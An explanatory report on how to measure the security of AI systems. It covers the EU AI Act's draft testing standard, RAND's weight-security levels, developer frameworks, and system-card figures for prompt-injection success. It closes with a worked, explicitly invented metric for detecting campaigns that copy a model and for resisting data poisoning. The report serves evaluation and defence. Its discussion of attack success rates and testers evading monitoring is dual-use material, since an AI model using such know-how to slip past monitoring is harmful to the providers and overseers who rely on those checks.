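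The Act requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in a high-risk system's instructions. The instructions must also describe the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but the Act does not specify a unit for it. The draft standard is meant to help fill this gap with "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It has sections on testing resistance to poisoning, testing confidentiality, and acceptance criteria. The testing chapter is about four pages long, so it is unlikely to set separate numerical limits for many kinds of system. Providers may also use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, but they must justify the choice in their technical documentation.

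The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When the comment period opened, CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed the draft as not harmonised under the Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

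### Grading security by the attacker

Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for their developers, published in July 2025, asks those whose models pose systemic risks to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Most of the code's security measures protect unreleased model parameters from theft, though one measure against insiders is to check training data for signs of tampering. The code requires no detection rate for either threat.

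Nevo, Lahav and colleagues developed a more detailed scale of this kind in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The weights are a model's parameters, and each of the five security levels describes an attacker who should fail to steal them:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
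| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable state agencies, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An assessor judges whether a whole organisation meets a level by comparing its controls with those RAND recommends for that level. Testers can show that a company falls short by stealing the file with a smaller operation than the level is meant to withstand, but nobody will run a billion-dollar trial to confirm SL5. The levels are only ranks, so SL4 does not mean twice the protection of SL2.

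RAND's security levels describe how hard it is to steal the file that contains a model's weights, for example by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. A rival who trains a surrogate on the model's answers doesn't need that file, because the provider sends the answers to any paying customer. A company could therefore secure its weights at SL5 and still sell a rival everything needed to copy a skill. However, evaluators who test resistance to copying could borrow RAND's practice of specifying the attacker's people, time and money before grading the defence.

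### What developers publish

Developers' safety frameworks also describe security mainly by which attackers it should stop. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security at roughly SL2 for models that reach its first misuse thresholds, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most capable states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties stronger security controls to more dangerous capabilities.

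System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include test results for hostile inputs. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that in one test a single prompt injection succeeded about one time in 20, while an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. Reporting success by number of attempts shows how many tries the attacker had, and would suit extraction equally well.

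Neither that card, nor OpenAI's for GPT-5, nor Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (all published in 2025) gives the number of queries needed to copy the model to a stated level of fidelity or skill. They also don't give the share of planted poisoned data that the developer's checks would find. The companies have released newer models since, and the reports on those may contain more.

The closest public sources give neither figure. Anthropic's reports on copying campaigns and the joint advisory of September 2026 do not include a detection rate. Souly and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, did not test the company's checks on its own training data.

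### A complete metric

Suppose a provider wants to report how well it prevents rivals from copying its model's programming skill. A complete statement could look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product and date | One named version, through the paid interface, 1–30 September 2026 |
| Access | Text answers only, up to 20 accounts per campaign |
| Budget | 100,000 queries and $20,000 per campaign |
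| Adaptive testing | Outside testers knew how the monitoring worked and could change tactics after each ban |
| Campaigns stopped before 10,000 answers | 34 of 40, or 85% (95% interval 70% to 94%) |
| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | 12 of 20,000, or 0.06% (95% interval 0.03% to 0.10%) |
| Programming score | Target 80%, best surrogate 55%, same starting model trained on permitted data 48% |
| Gain from the target's answers | 7 points (95% interval 4 to 10, five training runs of each model) |

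"We stop 85% of copying attempts" would be a fair summary of one row, but it would be of little use to a customer or regulator because the interval shows that the provider might miss as many as 30% of such campaigns. If the provider had stopped 340 of 400, the rate would still be 85%, but the interval would narrow to about 81% to 88%.

Even this low false positive rate matters, because copiers are rare. A provider with a million honest accounts and ten active campaigns of 20 accounts each would wrongly flag about 600 accounts. It would correctly flag about 170, assuming it flagged every account in the 85% of campaigns it stopped.

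The programming scores are necessary because a campaign may succeed before it is stopped. A tester banned after 9,000 answers counts as stopped, yet training on only 1,000 worked solutions in *s1* greatly improved performance in mathematics. The provider should therefore train surrogates on the answers from stopped campaigns too. Here the surrogate trained on permitted data scored 32 points below the target, and adding the target's answers closed 7 points, or about 22%, of that gap.

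The date matters because the provider may change the model, the interface or the monitoring. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests, which would be a reasonable time to stop using the old figures. A statement about poisoning could take the same form, giving the number of documents an attacker may plant as the budget and the attack success rate after filtering as the result.
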